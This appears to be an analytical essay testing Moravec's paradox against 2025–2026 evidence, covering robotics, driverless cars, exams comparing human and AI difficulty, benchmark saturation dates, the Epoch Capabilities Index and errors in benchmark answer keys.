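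Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive while people kept the jobs for social and legal reasons, a prediction that would be hard to disprove. One of the few direct tests is Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation in which models ran a small vending business. Margondai and colleagues report that every model failed in some runs and could not recover. Newer models may well do better, and running a vending machine is very different from running a company.

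Erdil was right about the three manual trades, but most other theories would also have predicted that AI would master them late. Mathematics and software have advantages unrelated to evolution, since there is a great deal of text about them, programs can check many of the answers, and AI companies spend heavily on both. Plumbing has none of these advantages. The accuracy of the forecasts therefore doesn't show that Erdil's explanation is better than the others. Better evidence would come from an ancient skill on which developers have spent a lot of money or for which they have plenty of data, such as driving.

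### Household robots and driverless cars

Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. Moravec had expected much faster progress. In 1991 he forecast that the first general-purpose robots would arrive between 2000 and 2010 and would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. By 2000 his forecasts were more modest. *Ripples and Puddles* predicted that the first mass-market home robot would be a small vacuum cleaner that maps the house, charges itself and empties its own dustbag. Vacuum cleaners like that are now common. His forecasts were least accurate for tasks in which the robot had to handle objects.

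Driverless cars are much further along. Waymo (2026), the Alphabet company that runs the largest American service, provided 15 million rides in 2025 and was providing more than 400,000 a week in six metropolitan areas by February 2026. Its co-chief executive told Bloomberg that it would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). The service had opened in 14 cities by early September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Waymo does not publish full fleet figures, but Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that add up to about 3,600 cars for the ten largest fleets, a third of them around San Francisco.

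The cars are also safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. Waymo's cars drove 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Deaths alone are too rare to compare yet, because human drivers would have caused only about three at the US rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. The comparison covers only city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), whereas a licensed person can drive on roads that nobody has mapped for them.

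Running the service is still expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The division has other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's.

Driving therefore counts as mastered in paid use, within limits. It depends on seeing moving things and judging where they will go, which animals did long before humans existed. The success fits Moravec's expectation that machines would eventually master such skills. It fits less well with Erdil's broader claim that any job that relies heavily on perception and movement will be difficult to automate, though driving took more than 15 years of road testing and billions of dollars, which may be what "difficult" means here.

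Self-driving cars probably got ahead of household robots because driving needs so little movement. A car only has to steer, speed up and slow down, mostly while avoiding contact. Housework consists mostly of handling objects, many of them soft, slippery or breakable, and every kitchen is different. On this view, handling objects is the hard part, and vision turned out to be easier than the evolutionary argument implies.

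### Image recognition fell early

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, makes a similar point about vision in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, where he also objects to how people choose the tasks they compare. Recognizing objects by sight is among the oldest skills, and it used to be a standard example of the paradox. Then, around 2012, neural networks suddenly became much better at it. They overtook people on a test of sorting photographs five years before GPT-3 wrote fluent text. Narayanan says that researchers had worked out most of the underlying science in the 1980s, before *Mind Children*, and that the breakthrough came only when they began running neural networks on graphics chips.

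AI matched people on tests of telling a cat from a dog and following a phone call about ten years before it could do research mathematics. This order is a problem for anyone who ranks tasks by evolutionary age. It also undermines Erdil's proxy, the gap between typical and best performers, which is small for the first two tasks because nearly everyone can do them, and enormous for research mathematics.

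If the ideas were ready in the 1980s and the hardware was not, that weakens Moravec's own position much less, because this is the delay he described. The researchers behind the 2012 breakthrough trained their network on two gaming graphics cards that together could do about 3 trillion operations a second, or 3% of his 1998 figure for the whole brain. The comparison is loose because training a network is a different job from running one, but computer vision did improve sharply once ordinary laboratories had hardware approaching the scale he had in mind.

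Hardware cannot be the only obstacle for robots, though. Erdil estimates that a single modern chip matches the brain's computing power, yet robots still cannot do housework. Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right, except for the chip's price, but robots are well behind his schedule.

Another defense of the evolutionary argument is that the ancient skill is seeing where things are, how they are moving and what to do about them, rather than sorting photographs. AI still miscounts coffee mugs, so this defense has some merit. But if "perception" always means the part that AI has not mastered yet, no evidence could refute the argument. Naming the tasks beforehand avoids this problem, as Moravec did with locomotion and hand-eye coordination and Erdil did with plumbers' work.

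Erdil can also reply that he never relied on a skill's age alone, and that vision researchers had large collections of labeled photographs. But he does not say how much data makes up for how much evolution, so a forecaster can attribute AI's early mastery of one ancient skill to the data and its late mastery of another to the skill's age.

### Language and reasoning

Language poses the reverse difficulty. It evolved recently, like arithmetic and chess, but computers only began to write fluently more than twenty years after Deep Blue. Erdil argues that they needed an enormous amount of text to make up for worse algorithms. Moravec could have explained the delay differently. In 1991 he grouped common-sense knowledge with perception, among the things that computers did a million times worse than people, and writing sensibly about everyday life takes plenty of common sense.

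Moravec was wrong about how machines would acquire common sense. In *Ripples and Puddles* he predicted that reasoning programs would continue to lack "comprehensive verbal common sense." He expected robots that learned to perceive and move to lead the way, with humanlike reasoning arriving only in their fourth generation. Language models instead learned a great deal of common sense from text, without a body. But the reasoning programs he had in mind relied largely on hand-written rules, and he had argued for years that learning from examples would matter more as computers improved.

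Narayanan doubts that there is a separate skill of abstract reasoning for evolution to have neglected. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were programs like STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs did well when the rules were fixed and complete but broke down in real situations. Reasoning about open-ended matters takes common sense, so if common sense is hard for AI, that reasoning must be hard too. Moravec partly agreed, calling reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and holding that it works only because of the older sensory and motor knowledge underneath. He also thought that people use their ability to see shapes and symmetries to find geometric proofs.

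AI's mathematical results in 2026 are evidence against the strong form of this doubt. The same generation of models that produces original proofs still makes mistakes about simple pictures, so research-level reasoning does not seem to require anything like human sight. A defender of Narayanan could answer that the models still depend indirectly on human perception and experience of the world, because people with eyes and hands wrote the text they learned from. That text may hold enough of what those people knew about space and objects for a model to reason with. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this, because nobody has a large body of mathematics written by anything other than people.

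Narayanan's account of where AI reasons well is better supported. He suggests that AI may be held back by a lack of verifiers, meaning reliable ways to tell good answers from bad ones. Mathematics allows as wide a range of ideas as any subject, but its rules of proof are fixed, so a program can reject a bad step in a proof, which no program can do for a legal argument.

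## Whether tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI

People usually repeat Moravec's paradox as a slogan, without the evolutionary argument behind it. The slogan implies a negative rank correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for AI. Narayanan complains in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that AI researchers have repeated this claim for decades without testing it. Forecasters would like it to be true, because it is much easier to find out what people struggle with than to guess what the next model will do.

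### The tasks nobody writes about

Narayanan suspects that the paradox looks true because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. He sorts tasks into four groups, according to whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Researchers like tasks such as playing soccer, which are easy for people and hard for AI, because people show that the task can be done. Companies invest in tasks such as searching the web, which are hard for people and easy for AI, because the results are useful. The other two groups attract little interest. Measuring an image's brightness and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both, and programmers write code for such tasks every day. Predicting stock prices or next year's hit songs is hard for both, and there is little progress to discuss.

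Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each group, and researchers discuss all the interesting ones but only five from each dull group.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Like tic-tac-toe: 25 tasks, 5 discussed | Like soccer: 25 tasks, 25 discussed |
| Hard for people | Like web search: 25 tasks, 25 discussed | Like predicting stock prices: 25 tasks, 5 discussed |

Suppose each task is scored 1 if it is hard and 0 if it is easy, once for people and once for AI. If each interesting group, where the two scores differ, has n tasks and each dull group, where they match, has k, the correlation between the scores is (k − n) ÷ (k + n). For all 100 tasks this is (25 − 25) ÷ 50, or 0, so knowing that a task is hard for people doesn't help predict whether it is hard for AI. For the 60 tasks that researchers discuss, it is (5 − 25) ÷ 30, or about −0.67, a strong inverse relationship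 that comes entirely from which tasks they discuss. Spearman's rho gives the same numbers because each score has only two values.

The numbers are invented, so they show only that selection could produce the paradox. If the interesting groups are larger than the dull ones, the paradox is true and the researchers' choices exaggerate it. Nobody can check this by counting, because there is no agreed list of all tasks and no obvious way to decide how many tasks resemble tic-tac-toe.

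Narayanan's description also fits some fields better than others. Open problems in mathematics were hard for both people and AI until 2026, and AI companies worked on them very publicly. But even there, successes get most of the attention. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve in October give people much less to write about than the ones it solved.

### How Google built an exam from easy questions

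A fair test of the slogan would ask people and models the same kinds of question. Kelly and colleagues did this for Humanity's First Exam, the test that includes the coffee mugs. How they chose the questions greatly affects what their comparison can show.

The researchers started with social media posts about a new model's silly mistakes. From these and other examples they listed 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, sorting a list or following an arrow in a picture. In May and June 2026 they wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple to explain, that it needed no expertise and that a failure would look absurd. For 315 of the 321 seeds that passed, the researchers managed to write four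 variants, changing the names or the layout but not the skill, and again kept only variants that some model failed.

Four people then answered each seed using only pen and paper or a blank scratchpad. The questions were harder than the word "easy" suggests. Individual raters were right 80.3% of the time, and at least two of the four failed on 64 of the 315 seeds. Kelly and colleagues discarded the families of those 64 seeds, and then another 115 families after an audit for ambiguous pictures, wrong answer keys and similar faults. They kept the seed and three variants from each of the remaining 136 families, for a total of 544 questions. On the seeds they kept, individual raters were right 90.8% of the time.

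The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When all sixteen answers across a family had to be correct, those five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest model fell from 68.7% to 18.6%.

On a single try, the best models did better than a lone person without a calculator. Only five or six months earlier, every question had been causing errors in at least one leading model or its cheaper version, so most of the questions had already become easy for both people and AI. There is no human score to compare with the 85.8% on the sixteen-answer standard, because each rater answered each seed once and never saw the variants. A rater who was right 90.8% of the time, with errors falling at random, would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster on particular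 questions, so the true figure should be higher.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, though 58% of the questions include a picture. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting made up 23%. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in the test, assigned these labels, but a Google model that classified the same wrong answers put the share for perception at 72%.

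Letting models think for longer gives better evidence that seeing is a separate difficulty. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its sixteen-answer score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on arithmetic and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Evidently, a model that miscounts the keys on a ring can't fix that mistake by checking its work.

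### What the human comparison can support

People and models struggled with different categories. The human raters were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on vision (84%). Models scored 98% on mathematics and rule-following but 83% on vision. The same reversal held across 19 narrower categories (rho = −0.64). People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost never got wrong, while counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

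The reversal is much smaller among individual questions. Models were right 89% of the time on seeds that all four raters solved and 93% of the time on seeds that one rater missed. That difference slightly supports the paradox, and Kelly and colleagues reasonably conclude only that agreement among people does not predict models' accuracy. The test is weak because they had already removed every seed that more than one rater missed. With only four raters, whether a seed gets three correct answers or four is also largely luck. If nine in ten people can solve a question, all four raters would solve it only about 66% of the time.

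The result for categories looks stronger, but it could come from how Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds rather than from Moravec's paradox. Suppose a writer needs a logic question that at least one model gets wrong. Models are good at logic, so the writer has to add premises and twists until a model fails, which also makes the question harder for people. A writer who needs a counting question can stop at a picture of overlapping keys, which most people can count without much trouble. The logic seeds therefore end up harder for people than the counting seeds, even if people find ordinary logic and ordinary counting equally easy. Newer models, which are better still at logic, then solve the logic seeds but still miscount the keys. Human and model scores would then run in opposite directions across the categories because the writers had to find questions that a model got wrong.

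Nobody knows how much of the −0.64 comes from this. Kelly and colleagues accept that their questions expose blind spots and do not represent what people ordinarily ask. They point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after or near the end of data collection, so nobody chose the questions to make those particular models fail. But the newer models tend to share the older ones' strong and weak subjects, so this helps less than it might. Human accuracy was also measured on all 315 candidate seeds, while the models' accuracy was measured only on the 136 that remained. This is probably a smaller problem, since the five models that the writers used for screening show the same order of categories on all 315.

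The raters' own mistakes are another reason for caution. Three out of four added or dropped a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. On another question, three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened. These are slips of attention by people working without tools, and a rater who knew that the answer mattered might have made fewer of them. In this exam, "hard for people" is closer to "easy to get wrong in a hurry" than to what Moravec meant when he compared chess with walking.

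### Long jobs at a computer

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, gives a different picture. It consists of 108 tasks that a person might do at a desk, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers counted a task as easy for people if it took a skilled person less than 30 minutes and hard if it took more than two hours. They counted it as easy for AI if the average partial credit earned by five models was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

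By these definitions, 76.3% of the jobs that were hard for people were also hard for the AI agents, compared with 57.4% of medium jobs and 44.4% of easy ones. Contrary to the paradox, AI tends to fail more often at jobs that take people longer. Time is an imperfect proxy for difficulty, though, since a job can be long and tedious without being difficult.

The pattern is weaker among jobs that were easy for people, only 11.1% of which were also easy for agents. The researchers attribute this to perception and timing. In one job, a moving pop-up covers part of a travel website. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent works from screenshots and clicks where the close button used to be. Agents had similar trouble with editing jobs that a person would check by looking at the result.

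This exception rests on little data. The shares for easy jobs, 44.4%, 44.4% and 11.1%, are all ninths, so the group may contain as few as nine jobs, with a single job making up the 11.1%. The researchers also set out to collect long, complicated jobs, which excludes most of the simple chores that are easy for both people and AI. Their older benchmark had plenty of those, with a median task that took a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of that benchmark but completed only 20.6% of the jobs in the new one, the best result of any model tested in June 2026. Newer models will have raised that figure, but across the two benchmarks, AI came to handle quick computer tasks before slow ones, much as a person would expect.

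### Difficulty within one subject

How hard people find a question has usually been a better guide to how hard it is for AI when all the questions are of one kind. The best-known early evidence comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024). They tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. For each subject they found a simple measure that matched what people expect to be hard, such as the number of carries in an addition, the number of letters in an anagram or how little known a city is. In all five subjects, models got fewer answers right as the measure went up.

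They also found that no level of difficulty was free of errors. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail when a user typed "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user wrote the sum with a plus sign. GPT-4 improved on the model before it mostly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. These models are long out of date, but the finding is an early version of what Kelly and colleagues saw in 2026. Harder questions produce more errors on average, and the errors on easy ones follow no pattern a user could learn.

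Later tests with better human data mostly support the finding that, on average, questions that are harder for people are also harder for models. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. For 339 of them, it has official error rates from hundreds of thousands of students, a far firmer measure of human difficulty than four raters' judgments. With little computing to spend on reasoning, models of every size did badly on the questions that most students missed. But of two models with almost the same overall score, one missed roughly the questions that students missed, while the other solved the hardest ones and missed some that students found easy. Human difficulty therefore predicts results for some models better than for others, even on a single exam.

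Human difficulty can also become a weaker predictor of AI performance as models improve, because a model that solves most of the tasks people fail has fewer failures left to predict. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 46.8% of those that all three got right. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three got wrong. The researchers read its answers and found no single explanation beyond its being better at coming up with candidate words and weighing them.

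*M3Kang* (2026) compares models with young students on contest mathematics. Most models did better on picture problems from the higher levels than on those meant for younger children. The paper attributes this to models' training on olympiad-style geometry, where they can often work out the answer without relying on the figure, so a problem that is harder for a child may be easier for a model. Overall, the paper found no significant correlation between the students' performance and the models'.

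Even in a subject without pictures, what is hard for people and what is hard for AI can be unrelated, depending on what "hard" means. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools studies of AI systems that mark schoolchildren's short written answers, and finds that models are not reliably worse at marking the questions on which human markers disagree. People disagree because the marking guide is vague, while models make mistakes because of children's spelling. Disagreement between markers is an unusual kind of difficulty, so this result probably has little bearing on exam questions.

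### Trivia that models never learned

General knowledge is a useful test because the same quiz can be easy on one topic and impossible on another. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 models 8,640 French quiz questions, each with four possible answers. The questions covered 288 topics, with three levels of difficulty in each. Averaged over all topics, accuracy fell as the quiz writers' difficulty level rose, from 60% on beginner questions to 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones.

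The topics mattered more. Every model correctly answered a question about the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but none correctly answered one about the color of the label on a bottle of the Belgian beer Delirium Tremens. Mosolova and Seddah picked the six topics on which models did best, including Alan Turing and cities of the world, and the six on which they did worst, including French cheeses and the tennis player John McEnroe. They gave the same questions to five French speakers. On the models' worst topics, the people scored higher than the models, and the people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. The models stayed near 25%, the score expected from guessing, at all three levels.

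The flat line doesn't prove that knowledge works differently in people and models, with people knowing a little about everything and models knowing a topic thoroughly or not at all. Mosolova and Seddah chose the worst topics by the models' average score, and a model choosing among four answers can hardly do much worse than guess. If a topic's average is close to 25%, the scores at all three levels must be too, whatever the model knows. A fairer comparison would choose topics by some other measure, such as how often they appear in training text, and then look at the slope.

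Still, some beginner questions were as hard as expert ones for these models, on topics that gave ordinary French speakers no great trouble. The human scores are rough because they come from only five people, all colleagues of the researchers. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and they answered from memory. When Mosolova and Seddah gave one of them a search engine, its accuracy rose from 47% to 79%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from gaps in the model's stored knowledge, and a product that can look things up would fail on different questions.

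### Why the ranking works in some places and fails in others

These results are consistent with each other if a task's difficulty for people predicts its difficulty for AI only when the same thing makes it hard for both. Additions with more carries give both people and models more chances to make an error. Questions about an obscure city are hard for both because they have rarely encountered it in text. Each level of mathematics builds on the one below, which may be why language models mastered the subject in roughly the order students do.

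The causes of difficulty differ between kinds of task. People have almost no trouble with overlapping keys, a moving pop-up or the color of a beer label, because they have good eyes, quick hands and years of ordinary life. A ranking of tasks by how hard people find them doesn't reveal these advantages, so a forecaster who knew only that people find counting easier than logic could not have predicted which one AI would master first. The rule that tasks hard for people are easy for AI gives the right answer in that case, but the wrong one for two-minute computer chores, which are easy for people and which AI mastered well before the long jobs.

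The sign of the relationship may depend on whether the set of tasks includes pictures. *HUME* (2025) compares people with nine language models on 19 combinations of a text task and a language, and finds that models tended to score higher on tasks on which people scored higher (rho = 0.52, with individual models between 0.30 and 0.57). Some of this correlation could come from the data rather than the tasks, because wrong or ambiguous answer keys would lower both scores. Still, 0.52 is far from −0.64, and *HUME* covers only text, whereas vision contributed most to the reversal in Humanity's First Exam.

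One way around the problem is to describe what each task requires instead of using people's success rates. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), since published in *Nature*, does this with 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and domain knowledge. Each scale has a written guide for rating any question. The researchers then estimate a model's ability on the same scales and predict which new questions it will answer correctly, including questions from benchmarks not used for the estimate. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work, the method can also explain why a model fails, which an overall score cannot.

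Eighteen separate demands replace the paradox's division of tasks into easy and hard, so a task like counting keys can score low on reasoning and high on another demand. But the predictions can only be as good as the list of demands. A moving pop-up is difficult for an agent because the screen changes between looking and clicking, and a person listing what makes office work hard might easily overlook that.

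## How quickly benchmarks are exhausted, and what the dates measure

Most dates for when language models gained an ability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. Saturation dates depend at least as much on when researchers wrote each test and how they chose the questions as on the order in which AI mastered science, programming and mathematics.

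The table below covers eight well-known benchmarks. A benchmark counts as saturated from the year a leading model first scored above 90% without dozens of tries at each question.

| Benchmark | Content | Released | First top score | Human baseline | Best recent score | Passed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | September 2020 | 44% | About 90%, an estimate for specialists | Above 90% | 2024 |
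| MATH | School competition problems | March 2021 | 7% | 40% for a doctoral student, 90% for an olympiad gold medalist | Above 90% | 2024 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | July 2021 | 29% | None | Above 90% | 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | November 2023 | 39% | 65% for specialists, on a wider set of questions | 96.0% | 2025 |
| OSWorld | Short jobs on a computer | April 2024 | 12% | 72% | 85.4%, on a corrected version | Not yet |
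| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | August 2024 | 33% | None | 95.5% | 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Unpublished advanced mathematics | November 2024 | Under 2% | None for the whole test | 97.6%, on the hardest tier | 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in over 100 subjects | January 2025 | About 8% | None | 65.0%, with search and other tools | Not yet |

The recent scores on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath are GPT-6 Astra's and come from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models achieved the SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld figures, which R&D World (2026) compared in June. Claude Fable 5.1 scored the 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam.

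The human baselines are much less reliable than the models' scores. MATH's baseline comes from only a handful of people, and MMLU's is an estimate. Humanity's Last Exam has no measured human score, and it is hard to see how anyone could get a useful one, since no person is an expert in classical Hebrew, hummingbird anatomy and category theory at once. For at least half of these tests, then, the saturation date doesn't show precisely when AI overtook people.

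Models passed 90% on six of the tests, in roughly the order researchers released them. They took about four years on MMLU and less than two each on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Researchers write a new benchmark because models have solved the old ones, and they aim it just beyond what current models can do, so models will usually pass 90% later on a newer test, whatever its subject.

OSWorld is the exception, since models passed 90% on two newer tests first. It is also the only one of the eight that requires a model to operate a computer through its screen, so the delay could reflect the same trouble with vision that Kelly and colleagues found. But the three strongest models in R&D World's table scored 85.4%, 85.0% and 85.0%, and a plateau like this may also mean that the remaining tasks are faulty.

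### One scale for many tests

Two models that both score 99% on MMLU, or both score 0% on FrontierMath, may differ greatly in ability. A single benchmark is informative only while models score in the middle of its range. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Its method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

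According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index describes each model by one number, its ability, and each benchmark by two, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is a logistic function, which traces an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 155 should score 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.

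A computer program estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together from published scores. This works because the results overlap. Suppose one developer tested an older model on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and another tested a newer model on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. The GPQA Diamond scores show how far apart the two models are in ability. If the newer model did well on GPQA Diamond but badly on FrontierMath, FrontierMath must be the harder test, so the program can estimate its difficulty relative to MMLU even though no model took both.

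In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way. Their 1,324 scores covered less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses 41 benchmarks.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water.

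The index represents a model's ability as one number, which its developers know is a simplification, and it depends on the logistic shape of the curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals on the scale come from the modeling assumptions, as they do for IQ, so nobody can say that going from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. That is a fair objection to treating points as amounts of intelligence, but it matters less for predicting when a benchmark will saturate, which only requires the curve to fit the scores.

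### How long a test lasts

A benchmark is useful roughly from when the best models score 10% until they score 90%. The slope times the gap between ability and difficulty is −2.2 (the natural logarithm of 1/9) at 10% and +2.2 at 90%, so ability must rise by 4.4 divided by the slope, in index points, between the two scores. Difficulty cancels out, so it affects when the useful period begins but not how long it lasts.

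GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released nearly fourteen months earlier in June 2024. That is a gain of about 1.5 points a month. At that pace, a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 takes 22 points to cross and lasts about 15 months, while one with a slope of 0.1 takes 44 points and lasts about 30. Progress on this scale has since been a little slower. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points, a gain of 16 in about thirteen months. At the newer pace, the same two benchmarks would last about 18 and 36 months.

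Real benchmarks have slopes like these. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Slope can even reverse the order in which two tests fall, as in this invented example:

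| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 150 | 145 |
| Slope | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ability needed for 10% | 139 | 123 |
| Ability needed for 50% | 150 | 145 |
| Ability needed for 90% | 161 | 167 |

Test B has the lower difficulty, and models reach 50% on it first. But they reach 90% on test A first, by 6 points, or about five months at the recent pace. The order in which models master the two tests therefore depends on whether mastery means scoring 50% or 90%.

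The slope depends largely on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can soon answer nearly all of them, and the curve is steep. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, the score rises slowly over several generations of models. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while mixed ones cover a wide range with more noise. A test's long life therefore doesn't show that its subject is hard for AI, since the test may just include a few very hard questions.

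How long a benchmark will last is hardest to predict when it is new. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them and the low scores all sit on the flat part of the curve. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, show how quickly models can leave the flat part. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.2 Pro soon reached 31%. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was at 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Part of that jump came from repairs to the test. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, missing one of the 41 private problems.

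### Questions that earlier models failed

Humanity's Last Exam excluded any question that leading models of the time could answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes the process. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models. About 13,000 questions did so and went to expert reviewers, who helped narrow them to a public set of 2,500.

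The first scores, between 2.7% and 8.5%, were therefore low partly by design. They were above zero mainly because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another try. The paper warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

A later model might also score higher just because its blind spots differ from those of the models that filtered the questions. The early results suggest this effect was small. Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, scored only 7.8%, while GPT-5 scored 25.3%, so most of GPT-5's gain probably came from something else, possibly greater ability or training on the questions, which were public by then.

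Filtering can change the order in which tests saturate. It guarantees that an exam from early 2025 is too hard for the models of early 2025, whatever its subject. The developers who checked SWE-bench Verified were looking for clear bug reports and fair tests, and did not remove the bugs that models could already fix. SWE-bench Verified's first top score was 33%, about four times that of Humanity's Last Exam, and this difference in method could account for much of the gap. The two saturation dates therefore don't show that repairing software is easier for AI than answering expert questions. If researchers filtered two tests against similar models at about the same time, filtering should mostly affect when the tests saturate rather than which saturates first.

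### Wrong answers in the key

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong and no model ever matches them. A score of 90% then requires a model to solve 94.7% of the remaining questions. On the logistic curve this takes another 3.5 index points if the slope is 0.2 and another 7 if it is 0.1, a delay of about three to six months. An error rate of 5% therefore mostly affects timing, but if 10% of the answers are wrong, no model can score above 90% however good it is, and the benchmark will seem to last longer than harder ones.

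SWE-bench Verified was thoroughly checked for such errors. It contains 500 bug reports from 12 Python projects. A model receives the code and a bug description, changes the code, and succeeds if the project's own tests then pass. Ninety-three software developers reviewed the problems, with three people on each, and Epoch AI later estimated the remaining error rate at 5% to 10%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

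In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. This suggests a ceiling on scores of about 84%, which looked real because top scores had been stuck at around 80%.

Claude Mythos 5 then scored 95.5%, which means it failed only about 22 problems and must have passed at least 60 or so of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. A faulty test might require a function name that the bug report never mentions. A model could guess the name from the rest of the code, as a good programmer could, or it could have learned the name from the real fix, which is on the public internet. The score therefore doesn't show whether skill or memory accounts for the difference between 84% and 95.5%.

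The tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes for 95 of the bugs and would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests. In the terms used for diabetic retinopathy, the SWE-bench Verified date marks when AI passed a test, and paid programmers have to meet a stricter standard.

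FrontierMath had even more errors. When models had collectively solved 57% of its problems, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% and allowed for 10% as a precaution. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The next month Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If a third of the original problems did have fatal errors, scores could not have risen much above two thirds. Without the corrections, FrontierMath would still look unsolved, and a forecaster could mistake the effect of the errors for a limit on the mathematics AI can do.

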